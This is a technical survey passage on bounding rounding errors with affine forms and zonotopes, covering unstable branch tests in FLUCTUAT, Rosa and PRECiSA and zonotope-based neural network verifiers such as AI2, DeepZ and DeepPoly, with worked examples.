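SATIRE also has to unroll loops, so it cannot bound the error of a filter that runs indefinitely, whereas FLUCTUAT can. Long nonlinear iterations remain difficult even when unrolled. SATIRE was tested on 20 steps of a conjugate gradient solver in single precision. Its relative error bound for the factor that sets the next search direction exceeded 1 from the first step, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the computed factor has the right sign.

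There is less evidence on how FLUCTUAT compares with these newer tools. *Numerical Fuzz* and *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) use the standard benchmark collection FPBench, but compare against FPTaylor and Gappa, not FLUCTUAT. Tao and colleagues consider PAF the state of the art among probabilistic analyzers, but say it is very slow even on programs of moderate size.

### Loss of relative error

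The standard bound limits the rounding error relative to the result, so small results have small errors. Goubault and Putot acknowledge that their domain loses this information. They would like to express each new rounding error in terms of the noise symbols of the rounded value, but the expression would no longer be an affine form. The analyzer instead uses a single error symbol, with a coefficient large enough to cover the error of the largest value in the range.

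In the example with 0.1 · x, the first part of the error, −7.45 · 10⁻¹⁰(1 + ε₁), equals −1.49 · 10⁻⁹ · x and so shrinks with x, but the second part, 3.72 · 10⁻⁹μ₃, does not. At x = 0.001, rounding the product can change it by at most 3.6 · 10⁻¹², about a thousandth of the 3.72 · 10⁻⁹ that the form allows. Near x = 0, the analysis gives no useful relative bound.

Even the example for Sterbenz's theorem runs into this. The theorem requires x ≤ 2y for the machine values, and from the forms above

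2(r_y − e_y) − r_x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 2.22 · 10⁻¹⁶μ₂.

At x = 0, where ε₁ = −1, this can be slightly negative, although the machine would compute y as exactly 0. The printed forms therefore do not prove the condition near zero, and an analyzer needs an additional argument for small x.

Having only an absolute bound often matters little for control software, because engineers compare rounding errors with the absolute accuracy of sensors and actuators. The approach also works unchanged for fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors have an absolute bound. Users who need a relative bound can divide the absolute bound by the result's smallest possible magnitude, as Tirpankar and colleagues do, but this fails if the result can be 0. Gappa, FPTaylor, Rosa and Daisy can all report relative bounds. FPTaylor and Gappa needed explicit input ranges for the comparison in *Numerical Fuzz*, which used [0.1,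 1000] for every variable, a range that excludes zero.

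## When rounding changes the branch taken

Using the triplet of machine value, real value and error assumes that the real and floating-point executions take the same branch at every test. But a test that depends on a rounded value can be true in real arithmetic and false in floating-point arithmetic, or the reverse. A test where this can happen is called unstable. When the two executions take different branches, the error includes the difference between what those branches compute.

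The usual join misses this gap. The analyzer bounds the error when both executions take the first branch, does the same for the second branch, and takes a bound that covers both results. It never considers the two executions taking different branches. Goubault and Putot (2013) note in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* that all existing error analyses had this problem. FLUCTUAT printed a warning when a test might be unstable, but its error bound could then be wrong. Over a range of inputs, nearly every test is potentially unstable, so a warning alone doesn't help much.

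### A test with its boundary at 2

Goubault and Putot illustrate their solution with a small program. The real value of x lies in [1, 3], and the machine value is larger by a small error u > 0.

```
if x <= 2:
    y = x + 2
else:
    y = x
```

The real value is 2 + ε₁ and the machine value is 2 + ε₁ + u. (In this analysis the error is the machine value minus the real value, the opposite of the sign in the previous section.) Each execution takes the first branch if its own value is at most 2, which gives four combinations:

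| | Machine: x + 2 (ε₁ ≤ −u) | Machine: x (ε₁ > −u) |
|---|---|---|
| Real: x + 2 (ε₁ ≤ 0) | ε₁ ≤ −u | −u < ε₁ ≤ 0 |
| Real: x (ε₁ > 0) | impossible | ε₁ > 0 |

The real and machine executions take different branches exactly when the real input is above 2 − u and at most 2. On those inputs the real result is 4 + ε₁ and the machine result is 2 + ε₁ + u, so the error is −2 + u.

The older analysis finds an error of u + δε₂ in the first branch, where δ bounds the rounding of x + 2, and u in the second. It joins them to u + δε₂. For u = 10⁻⁶ in double precision, it would therefore report an error of about 10⁻⁶ when the true error can be almost −2. The new analysis adds a discontinuity error, the difference between the real-valued forms of the two branches on the inputs where the executions diverge:

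(2 + ε₁) − (4 + ε₁) = −2 for −u < ε₁ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A smaller u leaves the jump at −2 but makes divergence rarer and so harder to find by testing. With u = 10⁻⁶ and inputs drawn uniformly from [1, 3], finding one case would take two million runs on average.

### The general join

For each variable, the analyzer now keeps three affine forms: R for the real value, E for the rounding error, and D for the discontinuity error. It also keeps two sets of constraints on the noise symbols, Φr for inputs whose real execution reaches the current line and Φf for inputs whose machine execution reaches it. At a test, the analyzer leaves the forms unchanged and applies the condition to R to update Φr and to R + E to update Φf.

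Now let X and Y be the descriptions at the ends of two branches. If the machine execution comes through X and the real one through Y, the error is

(R_X + E_X) − R_Y = E_X + (R_X − R_Y).

The join of the rounding errors already covers E_X. The rest goes into the discontinuity error, which is the join of four parts:

- D_X and D_Y, from earlier tests
- R_X − R_Y, restricted to Φf of X and Φr of Y
- R_Y − R_X, restricted to Φf of Y and Φr of X.

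If no input satisfies both constraints, as in the impossible case above, the analysis omits that part. The result is sound if, for every input and every possible pair of branches, the machine value minus the real value lies within the joined E plus the joined D.

The form R_X describes the real value when the real execution takes X, but the analyzer also uses it as the base for the machine value when the machine execution takes X, so it must be valid on both sets of inputs. In the example, the second branch has to cover ε₁ from −u upward, so the joined form for y must cover [2 − u, 4]. The paper prints 3 + ε₆, which covers only [2, 4]. For a real input of 2 − u/2, the machine returns 2 + u/2. The printed forms allow machine values only down to 2 + u − δ, so they exclude this result unless δ is at least u/2.

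### Branches that agree at the boundary

Many tests separate pieces of a continuous function, and taking the wrong branch at such a test causes little error. Goubault and Putot's example computes t = y − x if x < y and t = x − y otherwise, where x and y lie in [−1, 1] and each has an error of at most u. With x = ε₁ and y = ε₂, the real execution can take the first branch while the machine execution takes the second only if ε₁ − ε₂ lies between −2u and 0. The discontinuity error is then 2(ε₁ − ε₂), which lies in [−4u, 0]. The opposite case gives the same range.

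This proves that the test is harmless, although the bound is loose. Adding the propagated input error gives a total bound of 6u, while the true error, apart from rounding in the subtraction, is at most 2u. The proof also needs a constraint on the difference ε₁ − ε₂, because separate intervals for ε₁ and ε₂ would still let each take any value in [−1, 1], allowing a discontinuity error of up to 4. The analyzer can avoid general linear programming by introducing a new symbol for ε₁ − ε₂ and bounding it with an interval.

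Nonlinear branches are harder, because linearization can create a jump where there is none. Suppose both branches of the first program also compute z = x². The analyzer linearizes the square around the middle of each branch's range, which gives, up to terms of order u,

z = 3.875 + 3ε₁ + 0.125ε₃ in the first branch
z = 3.875 + 5ε₁ + 0.125ε₅ in the second.

At the boundary ε₁ = 0, these forms can differ by 0.25, since ε₃ and ε₅ are formally independent. But ε₃ stands for 8(ε₁ + 0.5)² − 1, which is 1 at the boundary. For ε₁ in [−0.25, 0], its slope is between 4 and 8, so

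1 + 8ε₁ ≤ ε₃ ≤ 1 + 4ε₁.

A similar bound keeps ε₅ close to 1. The two terms then nearly cancel, and the discontinuity error is at most a constant times u.

ReLU is also continuous, because both of its branches give 0 at 0, but a classifier's choice of the highest-scoring class is not.

### What FLUCTUAT found

Goubault and Putot ran the analysis on four programs, including an interpolator of the kind common in embedded software. The interpolator has slope 2.25 up to an input of 5, slope 1.1 up to 25, and stays at 33.25 after that. For inputs in [0, 100] with an error of up to 10⁻⁵, FLUCTUAT bounded the output error by [−3.55 · 10⁻⁵, 2.4 · 10⁻⁵]. Both tests are unstable, but the pieces meet at the breakpoints, so the output error is of the same order as the input error.

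A square root function adapted from industrial code has a jump at 2, where it switches from a polynomial that gives 1.4375 to one that gives 1.4142. For inputs in [1, 2] with an error between 0 and 0.001, the older analysis bounded the output error by [−0.00053, 0.00009]. This is wrong, because a real input just below 2 and a machine input just above it give results that differ by 0.0233. The new bound, [−0.0394, 0.0390], comes mostly from the discontinuity. It is sound, but its endpoints are about 1.7 times the size of the actual jump.

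The same method works when the uncertainty comes from a sensor. In a model of a car's transmission, from earlier work by Majumdar and Saha, the software sets two pressures from a measured angle and speed. When each measurement can be off by up to 1, FLUCTUAT calculated that one pressure is always 1000 and that the other can be off by 1000 in either direction. This worst case can actually occur, because at speed 14 an angle of 34 gives 1000 and an angle of 35 gives 0. Such a jump may be a design error that more precise arithmetic would not fix. Goubault and Putot mention an F-22 that almost crashed in 2007 after crossing the international date line, because of a discontinuity in how its software treated dates.

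The last program was the single-precision Householder square root from the previous section, with inputs in [16, 16.002]. FLUCTUAT bounded the difference between the machine result and the true root by 1.19 · 10⁻⁶, over a hundred times the bound in real arithmetic, and attributed most of the error to the stopping test. The bound holds only for runs that finish, and the program does not finish for some of these inputs.

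### Comparing pairs of paths

Rosa also bounds the discontinuity error, by analyzing each pair of paths the two executions could take. In each pair, the real execution computes f₁ from the exact input x, and the machine computes a rounded version of f₂ from the inexact input x̃. Rosa splits the error into the effect of the input error on f₁, the gap between f₁ and f₂ at x̃, and the rounding within f₂. It bounds the gap with an SMT solver, using only inputs close enough to the boundary for the paths to diverge. The number of pairs can grow exponentially, but Rosa discards the many impossible ones early.

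*Towards a Compiler for Reals* compares the resulting bounds with FLUCTUAT's on 20 programs and variants, including these:

| Program | Rosa | FLUCTUAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic spline | 1.25 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 12.00 |
| Styblinski | 4.81 · 10⁻⁸ | 121.16 |
| Jet engine, poor fit | 0.8825 | 9.305 |
| Square root with the jump at 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0394 |
| Interpolator | 3.40 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 · 10⁻⁵ |

Rosa's bound was tighter on every benchmark except the interpolator, but its slowest analysis took more than 45 times as long as FLUCTUAT's. On the spline, FLUCTUAT reported a large discontinuity where there is practically none. Its local correction for nonlinear branches was apparently not enough, at least in the version and settings tested. FLUCTUAT's better result on the interpolator is doubtful. If the input error was 10⁻⁵, as in the original experiment, the slope of 2.25 alone can produce an output error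 of 2.25 · 10⁻⁵, so FLUCTUAT's figure of 1.0 · 10⁻⁵ cannot bound the total error.

*On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) applies the path-pair method to the main example of Ghorbal and colleagues, which returns x/10 if x² − x ≥ 0 and x² + 2 otherwise. At x = 1 the branches give 0.1 and 3, so taking the wrong branch can cause an error about as large as the result. Earlier work missed this because it bounded only the program's output range. The paper's tool can also help programmers choose a branch threshold. One program approximates √(1 + x) for small x and calls the library function otherwise. The tool proved that this program met its accuracy requirement, but the proof failed when the programmers moved the threshold to 10⁻⁴.

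PRECiSA, a tool developed with NASA, keeps a symbolic error formula for each combination of real and machine paths. In *Rigorous Floating-Point Round-Off Error Analysis in PRECiSA 4.0*, Titolo, Moscato and colleagues give a function that computes when two aircraft will be at the same altitude. From their relative altitude s and relative vertical speed v, it returns −s/v if sv < 0 and −1 otherwise. If the real and machine executions take different branches, the error is |s/v − 1|, apart from rounding in the division. (The paper has a sign error in one of the two cases.) When s and v have opposite signs, this error is at least 1, and it grows without limit as v approaches 0. PRECiSA maximizes each formula over the input ranges and reports the largest result. It also generates a proof that the theorem prover PVS can check, which neither FLUCTUAT nor Rosa is reported to do. It can merge paths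 to limit the number of cases, but it keeps stable and unstable paths separate.

A bound on the jump is of little use if the jump is too large to accept. Titolo (2020) warns that a wrong branch could make aircraft choose uncoordinated avoidance maneuvers, or make a program misjudge whether a drone is inside a permitted area. To prevent this, *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) rewrites the program so that it returns a warning instead of an answer near the boundary. If rounding changes an expression by at most η, the new program treats "expression ≤ 0" as true when the computed value is at most −η, treats it as false when the value is above η, and returns a warning otherwise. In the first example, where the expression is x − 2 and η = u, the program returns a warning for machine values of x above 2 − u and up to 2 + u. The executions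 diverge only in the upper half of that range, so about half of the warnings would be unnecessary.

### Loops that recover from a wrong branch

In some loops, the individual decisions are discontinuous but the final result hardly depends on them. The CORDIC algorithm finds cos β by rotating a vector through smaller and smaller angles. It rotates forward if the total angle θ is below β and backward otherwise, until θ is within 10⁻¹⁰ of β. A wrong decision in the first pass changes the rotation parameter from 1/2 to −1/2. Later passes correct this, but an analysis that compares branches at each join would report a large discontinuity.

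Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, treat such a loop as a whole. They call a program f robust if

|f(i) − f(i′)| ≤ k|i − i′| + c

for all inputs i and i′ that are close enough together. The constant c allows small jumps. For instance, a program that inverts an increasing function by trying 0, e, 2e and so on is discontinuous, but it is accurate to within e if it makes no other errors.

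Their method separates the variables that decide when the loop stops, here θ, from those that hold the result. The proof then needs four bounds:

- If the decisions are fixed, changing the input by d changes the result by at most k₁d + c₁.
- If two sequences of decisions, run on the same input, leave θ a distance a apart, the results differ by at most k₂a + c₂.
- Changing the input by d moves the set of stopping values by at most k₃d + c₃.
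- Any two stopping values for the same input are at most c₄ apart.

If the loop terminates, it is robust with k = k₁ + k₂k₃ and c = c₁ + c₂ + k₂(c₃ + c₄). For CORDIC, k₃ = 1, c₃ = 0 and c₄ = 2 · 10⁻¹⁰, so θ ends at nearly the same value whichever branches the program takes. The second bound is difficult to prove. Gazeau and colleagues proved it by hand and do not claim that this is easy to automate. They also applied the method to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, where a small change in the distances can alter the order in which it visits nodes but has little effect on the length of the shortest path.

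### Following both branches at run time

The analysis can also happen while the program runs. *Abstract Compilation for Verification of Numerical Accuracy Properties* (Jacquemin, Maurica et al., 2019) replaces each floating-point number in a C program with an abstract value that includes its error bounds, then runs the modified program. If a test is unstable, a loop around it makes the program run each possible path. *Runtime Abstract Interpretation for Numerical Accuracy and Robustness* (Védrine, Jacquemin et al., 2021) defines where the repeated section starts and ends, and merges the results at its end.

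Jacquemin and colleagues give the example of a table lookup that interpolates between entries y[0], y[1] and so on. It should return y[0] for negative inputs, but it converts the input to an integer index by rounding toward zero, so −0.99 gets the index 0. At −1 the function returns y[0], and just above −1 it returns almost 2y[0] − y[1]. The jump is as large as the difference between y[0] and y[1], and more precise arithmetic would not remove it.

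Running the program avoids much of the imprecision of static analysis, since pointers, indices and communication with other systems have actual values. Jacquemin and colleagues used the method on industrial programs with tens of thousands of lines. But the guarantee covers only a narrow band of values around each scenario they ran, whereas FLUCTUAT, Rosa and PRECiSA cover the whole input range.

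## Pushing zonotopes through a neural network

In the programs above, affine forms lose precision at products, tests, joins and loops. A feedforward ReLU network has no loops, multiplies its variables only by fixed weights, and branches only inside max(0, x), so affine forms represent most of its arithmetic exactly. If a zonotope with center c and generators g₁, …, gₙ describes the inputs of a layer Wx + b, the values before the activation function form the zonotope with center Wc + b and generators Wg₁, …, Wgₙ. The noise symbols stay the same, so the new forms keep their relation to the network's inputs.

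A convolutional layer is also an affine map, with the same few weights repeated across the image. Average pooling is affine too, as are skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. The only operations that lose precision are activation functions and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neurons' values.

The shared symbols also help when comparing output scores. Suppose the correct class has the score 2 + ε₁ and another class has 1 + ε₁. The ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2] overlap, but the correct class's score is always higher by 1. A verifier subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score in affine form and checks that the lower bound of the difference is positive.

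### AI2: ReLU as a branch

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) treats a network as a program with branches. ReLU becomes a test, applied to each neuron in turn, of whether the value is at least 0. Max pooling over four neurons becomes a test with four cases, one for each neuron that could be the largest. For each case, the analyzer intersects the current description with the case's condition (an operation called meet) and applies an affine map. It then joins the results.

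This scheme needs only operations that general-purpose abstract domains already have, so AI2 could use the boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from the APRON library. Gehr and colleagues cite Taylor1+ for the zonotope domain, and for the meet they cite its 2010 extension, which narrows the ranges of noise symbols.

A general join doesn't suit ReLU well, though. If a neuron has the value x = 2ε₁ before the ReLU, the branches return 2ε₁ and 0. The midpoint join from the section on functional abstraction gives ε₁ + η₁, with range [−2, 2]. If the analyzer has narrowed ε₁ to [0, 1] in the first branch, the faster join gives 1 + η₁, which has the exact range [0, 2] but no longer depends on x. Neither join uses the fact that the branches agree at x = 0. Joining is also slow, because the analyzer has to do it for every unstable neuron, meaning a neuron whose range before the ReLU contains both negative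 and positive values.

The worked example in *AI2* shows a further difficulty. After an affine layer, two neurons have the values

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃
x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

For the branch x₁ ≥ 0, the paper narrows ε₂ to [0, 1]. The resulting set still contains every pair with x₁ ≥ 0, but ε₂ no longer has its original meaning. For example, ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −0.5 and ε₃ = −1 give x₁ = 0.5, but the narrowed range excludes these values. The step is therefore sound for the shape of the set but not for its relation to the inputs. A method that preserves the meaning of the symbols could not narrow any of the three ranges here. A robustness proof needs only the shape of the output set, so the example still proves that the second output is never smaller than the first.

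### A direct transformer for ReLU

Later in 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, introduced DeepZ, a verifier that replaces the meet and join with a formula for each neuron. Let x be a neuron's affine form before the ReLU, with range [l, u]. The output is exactly x if l ≥ 0 and exactly 0 if u ≤ 0. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation, which is a simpler set that encloses the graph of max(0, x) over [l, u].

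To find one, pick a slope λ between 0 and 1 and look at the difference max(0, x) − λx. It is 0 at x = 0 and grows in both directions, reaching −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u. The graph therefore lies between the lines

λx and λx + max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

A larger λ increases the first term in the maximum and decreases the second, so the strip is narrowest where they are equal. That gives λ = u/(u − l) and a height of −ul/(u − l). The transformer follows the middle of the strip and covers half the height on either side with a new noise symbol:

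y = λx + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This is the Chebyshev approximation from the section on affine forms. For x = 2ε₁, it gives y = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. The coefficient of ε₁ is the same as in the midpoint join, but the error term is half as large.

Singh and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the area of the enclosing parallelogram in the plane of x and y, among transformers that change only the form of y. The minimal area is −ul, twice that of the smallest convex set around the graph, which is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The factor of two arises because a zonotope must be symmetric about its center, as it did for the triangle in the comparison with octagons.

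Minimizing the area for each neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound on the network's output. Singh and colleagues mention that one could instead minimize the volume of the whole zonotope, but this takes too much computation and cannot be done neuron by neuron. The formula also gives y the range [λl, u], whose lower end is negative, although ReLU never returns a negative number. In the example from *AI2*, the direct transformer gives the difference of the two outputs a lower bound of −0.5, so it cannot prove that the second output is at least as large as the first, whereas AI2's step for the shape alone can.

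The error coefficient μ is at most an eighth of the width u − l, with equality when the range is symmetric around 0. As long as a neuron's range stays centered on 0, narrowing it reduces the ReLU's error only in proportion to the width, whereas the error of a product shrinks with the square of the width. Narrowing helps more when it makes the neuron stable, because the error is then zero.

Later papers sometimes misattribute the formula. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, credit it to Gehr and colleagues, whose paper uses the meet and join instead.

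### A network with two hidden neurons

Let x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let the network compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂.

Both neurons have the range [−2, 2] before the ReLU, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2 for each:

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄
y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The terms with ε₂ cancel in the sum, and y lies in [−1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for each hidden neuron and [0, 4] for y. Checking each combination of positive neurons shows that y always equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so its exact range is [0, 2].

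| Method | Range of y | Range of y − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [−1, 5] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| Exact | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

Neither of the first two ranges for y contains the other. The interval analysis has the better lower bound because it keeps every ReLU output nonnegative, and the zonotope has the better upper bound because it records that x₂ pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. Running both and intersecting the results, as INTLAB does for affine forms in general, gives [0, 3].

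If both neurons instead use a slope λ between 0 and 1/2, the zonotope gives the range [−2λ, 4 − 2λ]. Its width is always 4, so λ only moves the range up or down. The slope with the smallest area, λ = 1/2, gives the best upper bound and the worst lower bound among these choices, so the best slope depends on which bound the property needs.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of shared symbols. The zonotope's form for y contains x₁, so y must lie between x₁ and x₁ + 2. If x₁ is then fixed at 0.5, the form bounds y to [0.5, 2.5] without another pass through the network, while the interval for y remains [0, 4]. The exact range in that case is [1, 1.5].

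For inputs in [0, 1], x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so only the second neuron is unstable. Its parameters are λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, and the output is

y = 1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

with range [0, 2.5]. Intervals give [0, 3], and the exact range is [0, 2]. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through this case and get [0, 3], because they use 1/2 for μ. Their bound is sound, but it is no better than the interval bound. With h₁ − h₂ as the output, this is the network from the first section, where intervals gave [−1, 2]. The zonotope improves that to [−0.5, 2], which still isn't enough to rule out a negative output.

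### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and the hyperbolic tangent are S-shaped: they are steepest in the middle and flatten toward both ends. For such a function f on [l, u], DeepZ uses the slope at whichever endpoint is flatter, λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)). It draws one line with this slope through the left end of the graph and one through the right end. Since the function is at least this steep everywhere in between, the graph stays between the lines:

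y = λx + μ₁ + μ₂ε_new
μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))
μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

The resulting form has exactly the same range as f, so it corresponds to the minimum-range approximation. Singh and colleagues show that it has the smallest area among relaxations with that property.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the formulas give 0.420x + 0.342ε, which has the exact range [−0.762, 0.762]. (The paper prints μ₂ without the outer brackets, so the factor ½ applies only to f(u). The coefficient would then be 0.302, and the form would be unsound because its range would not include tanh(1).) A verifier can also use the slope of the chord, as Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *From Points to Sets*. This gives 0.762x + 0.082ε. The strip is a quarter as high, but the range grows to [−0.843, 0.843]. As with 1/x, the better choice depends on whether later layers can cancel the term in x.

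A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a noise symbol whenever its input is uncertain, while a ReLU neuron adds one only if it is unstable. DeepZ's running time therefore grows with the size of the perturbation on ReLU networks but hardly changes on sigmoid and tanh networks.

### The experiments of 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They considered brightening, in which every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, could independently take any value between its own and 1. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per collection.

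On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with intervals and 43 with zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, it proved 25 and 35. The advantage of zonotopes was clearest on a convolutional MNIST network, where intervals proved nothing for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at 0.025 and 0.045. AI2 needed at most a minute and a half per property on this network and up to an hour on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The largest convolutional networks had about 53,000 neurons. Polyhedra would have been more precise, but they took several days even on the smallest networks.

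AI2 could also keep a set of up to N zonotopes instead of joining them all into one. With N = 64, it proved 57 of 60 properties on a network of six layers of 200 neurons. Reluplex, an exact solver and the leading verifier at the time, proved three within its limit of one hour per property. On the network with nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none, though Reluplex did find counterexamples to some of the properties, which AI2 cannot do. (The figure of 45 is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that 64 zonotopes proved more than one zonotope at each of four values of δ. That would require at least 47.)

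In another experiment, Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare ways of training a network to resist attacks. For each of 20 images, they computed the direction in which a known attack changes the pixels, then searched for the longest line segment in that direction on which AI2 could prove that the classification stays the same. A line segment is a zonotope with one generator, so AI2 could represent the input set exactly. The average proven length was 0.026 for ordinary training and 0.209 for the best defense, which trains on the strongest perturbed images that a multi-step attack finds. These proofs cover only one direction per image, and an attacker can choose others.

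DeepZ's experiments used a more demanding perturbation, in which every pixel can change by up to a fixed amount in either direction. Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of each collection and allowed ten minutes per property. These are the results for their largest networks:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Pixel change | Proven | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
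| same | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| same | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, largest convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, with a skip connection | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks provably robust. The high percentages therefore reflect the training as much as the verifier. A fully connected network with 3,010 hidden neurons, trained on attacked images, reached 95% only for pixel changes up to 0.04. The 0.006 change on CIFAR-10 is also tiny, about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a typical image file.

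DeepZ proved 82% of the properties for a convolutional sigmoid network with 4,804 hidden neurons at a pixel change of 0.1, but only 33% for the tanh version.

On a network of 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found that AI2 was much slower than DeepZ and proved much less. Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, had the same precision as DeepZ but took up to 2.5 times as long. Fast-Lin also did not account for rounding errors in its own calculations, whereas DeepZ does so by storing each coefficient as a small interval.

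### Bounding backward instead of forward

DeepZ passes a set forward through the layers. The next year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*, introduced DeepPoly, which instead traces each bound back toward the inputs. For every neuron it stores an interval and two linear inequalities, a lower and an upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable ReLU the upper bound is the chord,

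y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

and the lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever leaves the smaller triangle. This triangle is never larger than DeepZ's parallelogram, and the two have equal area when l = −u.

To bound an output from above, the verifier replaces each neuron in its formula with that neuron's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and with its lower bound if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the two-neuron network, h₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and h₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding them gives

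y ≤ 2 + x₁ ≤ 3.

With the lower bounds h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, the result is [0, 3], the same range we get by intersecting the interval and zonotope results. DeepPoly finds this range in one analysis because its upper and lower bounds can have different slopes, whereas a zonotope's must be parallel.

Bounding the ReLU between parallel lines, as zonotopes do, can also give tighter bounds than DeepPoly. Let s lie in [−2, 2] and let a network with a skip connection compute max(0, s) − s/2, which equals |s|/2. The zonotope form for the ReLU is s/2 + 0.5 + 0.5ε, so the terms in s cancel and leave the exact range, [0, 1]. DeepPoly also finds the upper bound 1, but its lower bound is either 0 − s/2 or s − s/2, and both can be as low as −1.

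When few neurons are unstable, a zonotope pass also takes far less computation than DeepPoly. In a network with L layers of n neurons, DeepPoly traces the bounds of every layer back through all earlier ones, which takes on the order of L²n³ operations. A zonotope pass multiplies each layer's weight matrix by one column per noise symbol. If every neuron is unstable, each layer adds n symbols and the total is of the same order as DeepPoly's. Memory can still be a problem for zonotopes, since a layer of 20,000 neurons with 5,000 symbols needs 100 million coefficients.

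Finally, a zonotope pass produces a single set containing all possible outputs, which another computation can take as its input, whereas backward substitution bounds one linear expression at a time. Having the whole set is useful when a network controls a physical system, because the set of possible outputs at one moment determines the set of possible states at the next.

### Current verifiers

Since 2020, developers of network verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

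At least four of the seven tools use zonotopes. PyRAT, which came third, relies on several zonotope domains. Like FLUCTUAT, it comes from CEA. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came fourth and uses zonotopes to enclose the outputs. NNV and nnenum, which came fifth and sixth, mainly use star sets, which add linear constraints on the noise symbols. Both also use zonotopes for quicker approximations.

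The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like DeepPoly's. It runs on GPUs and adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent for the property being verified, rather than always using the slope that gives the smallest area. NeuralSAT, in second place, combines an abstraction of the network with the search techniques of logic solvers.

The ranking depends on more than the tools' abstract domains. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU, while the two tools ahead of it had one. CORA entered only nine benchmarks, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it skips, so its fourth place may understate its precision. The leading tools also divide hard problems into cases, by splitting the input box or by fixing the sign of unstable neurons, so a good result may come more from the search than from the bounds. With enough time, PyRAT will decide any property of a ReLU network this way.

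CORA also uses the dependence on the inputs that affine forms keep. According to its developers' description, it repeatedly encloses the inputs that could violate the property. The two-neuron network illustrates how such a step can work. Suppose an output of 2.5 or more is unsafe. The first pass gives an upper bound of 3, so it proves nothing. But it also gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so an unsafe output would require x₁ ≥ 0.5. A second pass over just these inputs has λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2 for both neurons, and

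y = 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2ε₃ + 0.2ε₄.

Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 2.4, and the property holds. Interval bounds could not have narrowed the search this way, because the range [0, 4] contains no information about which inputs produce a large output.

The networks in these competitions vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. PyRAT, NNV and nnenum also entered a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though they did not necessarily solve it. Stronger properties limit network size much more. Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes to compare a network's behavior on any two nearby inputs, rather than only around one chosen image. Their largest networks have hidden layers of up to 500 neurons, or six layers of 50. Earlier tools for this property handled networks with about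 15 neurons.

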